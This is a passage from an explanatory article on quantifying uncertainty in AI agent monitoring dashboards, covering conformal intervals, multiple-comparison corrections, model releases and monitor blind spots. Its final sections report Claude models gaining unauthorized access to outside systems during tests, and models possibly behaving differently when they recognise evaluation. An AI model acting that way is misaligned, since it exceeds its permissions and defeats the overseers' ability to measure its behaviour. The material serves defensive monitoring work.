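AgentPulse calibrates volatile agents separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. An agent counts as volatile if the standard deviation of its sentiment scores across platforms is at least 0.04. This brought the volatile group's average coverage up to the target, but two of its 15 agents were still below 75%, which is possible because the guarantee only covers the group as a whole.

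The same problem affects alarms. At Gao's 5% threshold, a monitor that used only the visible text raised two false alarms in 75 cases, or 2.7%. Both came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. A customer who mainly used the agent in Slack would have seen a false-alarm rate about five times the one on the dashboard.

To be 95% confident that an alarm threshold keeps a group's false-alarm rate below α, the operator needs at least m independent safe tasks from that group, where (1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05. That means 59 tasks for α = 5% and 29 for α = 10%. In one of Gao's experiments, only 23 were available, so the monitor set no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, not as a false-alarm rate of zero, and a dashboard should also show an abstention for any group with too few tasks.

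The company should define its groups, such as hours with and without write access, before looking at the test results. If it picks groups because their coverage was poor in one period, that poor coverage will partly reflect bad luck and may improve in the next period without any correction.

### Watching many metrics at once

If a dashboard shows 20 independent metrics, each with a 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 64%. The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the metrics, so that each bound has 99.75% coverage. This Bonferroni correction works regardless of how the metrics depend on each other. It makes the textbook interval about 54% wider, but it widens a confidence sequence much less. After 100 incidents in 10,000 sessions, the uniform mixture's range widens by only about 15%, because it already allows for many looks at the data.

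For prediction intervals, covering 20 hourly scores jointly 90% of the time with this correction requires 99.5% coverage from each interval, and therefore at least 199 past errors. Another method needs less data: divide each metric's error by its typical size, take the largest of the 20 results in each hour, and apply split conformal prediction to that maximum. Nine past hours are then enough for finite intervals. If the hours are exchangeable, all 20 scores will fall inside their intervals at least 90% of the time.

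Repeated checks within one task cause the same difficulty. If a monitor checks an agent at every step and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a task with 10 independent steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with 20 has a 64% chance. Gao recommends that dashboards report rates per task, because reviewers experience them that way.

Some dashboards display so many comparisons that avoiding every error would leave almost nothing to show. AgentPulse's 50 agents form 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the system puts an 80% interval around the difference in scores and leaves the two agents unranked if the interval contains zero. It ranked 847 pairs. Gao and colleagues say that at most 20% of the ranked pairs are in the wrong order, but the 20% limit applies to all 1,225 pairs. That would allow 245 errors, or 29% of the ranked pairs.

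They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, here the expected share of wrong orderings among the pairs that the dashboard ranks. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each pair, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.20 × k/1,225.
3. Rank the pairs up to that position and mark all others as uncertain.

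This reduced the number of ranked pairs to 612, because a p-value now had to be below about 0.10 instead of 0.20. Among the top ten agents, the share of unranked pairs rose from 18% to 28%. The guarantee requires the comparisons to be independent or positively dependent in a specific sense. Pairs that share an agent may not meet this condition. A version that works under any dependence would divide the 20% by about 7.7, which would leave fewer ranked pairs.

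A limit on the share of errors suits a list that people browse. If a single wrong bound could shut down the agent, the operator should use the Bonferroni correction instead.

### Releasing a new model version

The guarantees for the old version do not apply to a new one unless the operator can assume that it behaves the same way. The monitor should store the version with every observation so the operator can separate the records later. This is harder when an outside vendor supplies the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes rapid vendor releases as a barrier to monitoring.

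For the hourly risk monitor, the company can run the new version in a sandbox on copies of recent tasks before release. The errors from this trial give a provisional interval, but the sandbox may differ from real use. Until enough live errors are available, the dashboard should show the wider of the provisional interval and the old one, and mark it as provisional.

For the incident rate, the auditors start a new confidence sequence on release day. If the new version has a true rate of 1% and the counts match their averages, the uniform mixture needs about 2,700 sessions, or four weeks, before its upper bound falls below 2%. In that case, a company that requires a rate below 2% and releases a new version every two weeks could never show from one version's audits alone that the version meets the requirement.

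A staged release limits the uncertainty during those weeks. Suppose the old version's incident rate is bounded between 0.64% and 1.48%, and the auditors find no incidents in their first 100 sessions with the new version. The new version's upper bound is then 7.3%. If the new version handles a random 10% of all sessions, the upper bound on the overall rate is 0.9 × 1.48 + 0.1 × 7.3, or about 2.1%. This combines two 95% bounds, so it has at least 90% coverage.

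Frequent releases also give the bounds more chances to be wrong. Twelve 95% confidence sequences have up to a 46% chance of at least one error if they are independent. To keep the total below 5% however many versions follow, the operator can give release k an error probability of 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these probabilities add up to 5% over all releases. For the twelfth release, the upper bound after 1,000 clean sessions would be about 1.5% instead of 1.0%.

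### Matching methods to situations

| Situation | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant incident rate, random audits | Uniform mixture or betting confidence sequence | Not valid if the rate changes |
| Incident rate that may change | Empirical-Bernstein bound on the running risk, next to a short window | The running risk can be months out of date |
| Next score, stable stream | Split conformal prediction | Does not react to misses |
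| Next score, gradual changes | ACI or quantile tracking | No guarantee for a given hour |
| Next score, unknown speed of change | DtACI or SAOCP | Weaker guarantee of long-run coverage |
| Sudden lasting change | Alarm on a fixed rule, then a new calibration set | Useless intervals just after a reset |
| Recurring bursts | Separate copies of ACI for burst and ordinary hours | Usually misses the start of a burst |
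| Groups that differ in predictability | Separate calibration for each group | Less data per group |
| Few human labels | Random audits, with a bias-corrected AI judge | Imprecise if the judge reports many false incidents |
| New system, but experience with similar ones | Bayesian model with some process noise | Depends on the model being roughly right |
| No new labels | Assumed limit on how fast the rate can change | Soon too wide to be useful |

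Many monitors will need more than one method. The coding agent's dashboard could show a confidence sequence for the running risk, a ten-day window for the current rate, and ACI intervals for the hourly score, with a fixed interval running in the background to detect lasting changes.

### What to show next to a bound

NIST's report documents problems in monitoring AI systems, drawing on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It doesn't set requirements or explain how to quantify or display uncertainty. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and often didn't know what to measure. One workshop participant described recording the uncertainty of monitoring results as "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The report also lists how often to monitor as an open question. US federal agencies do have requirements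 for continuous monitoring, which the report traces to a White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum.

Without a standard, the operator has to decide what a reader needs to interpret the range. The coding agent's two monitors could show the following:

| Item | Incident rate | Hourly risk score |
|---|---|---|
| What the range covers | Average rate in all logged sessions since the release of version 3 | Average score in the next hour |
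| Guarantee | 95%, at every look | 90% in the long run, not in each hour |
| Assumptions | Random audits that find every incident in the sessions they check | Correct feedback on every miss |
| Age of the labels | Last audit yesterday | Last score 40 minutes ago |
| Last reset | Day 101, new version | Day 101, new version |
| Recent record | 12 incidents in 1,000 sessions | 31 misses in 250 hours (25 expected), longest run 2 |

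The auditors can't count misses, so the dashboard shows their raw counts instead. For the hourly score, 31 misses are within chance variation, but a reader would want to know if 20 of them came in a row. The dashboard should show the expected number of misses next to the actual number so readers don't have to calculate it.

An unlimited interval should appear as "no bound available". A blank space looks like a software fault, and the last finite interval would suggest more certainty than the current data support. The same message should appear when labels are too old to support the current claim. Rounding should widen the interval, with the lower limit rounded down and the upper limit rounded up, so that 0.64% to 1.48% becomes 0.6% to 1.5%.

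### Behaviour outside the monitor's view

A statistical bound covers only the sessions that auditors sample from. Suppose 2% of the coding agent's sessions leave no log, and audits of the rest put the incident rate between 0.64% and 1.48%. Any share of the unlogged sessions, from none to all, could contain incidents, so the rate across all sessions could be between 0.6% and 3.5%. Auditing more logged sessions would hardly narrow this range.

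*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed its Claude models could have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic had overlooked another set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. An error bar calculated from the 141,000 transcripts would not have accounted for this omission.

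Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The search's ability to detect incidents matters more than its size. A search that finds each incident with probability s finds all four with probability s⁴, which is 5% when s is 47%. Finding all four is therefore consistent with a search that misses about half of all incidents. The evidence is weaker still because all four occurred in tests built by the same company, so they may have been unusually similar.

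Detection becomes even less certain if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Rao and colleagues note that some models can tell when they are being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report expresses its main claims in words, for example that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The uncertainty is mostly about whether the tests could reveal the problem, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. A percentage with an error bar would therefore make the claim look more precise than it is.

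METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and it used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

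METR's doubt about detection applies to any dashboard that shows low risk. Suppose an assessment gives a low-risk result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. If low and high risk were equally likely beforehand, a low-risk result raises the probability that the risk is low only from 50% to 61%.

An operator can measure part of this blind spot by planting artificial incidents in the logs without telling the auditors. If the operator plants 60 incidents and the auditors find them all, the operator can be 95% confident that the auditors detect at least 95% of incidents of that kind. The test provides no information about kinds of incidents that nobody thought to plant.
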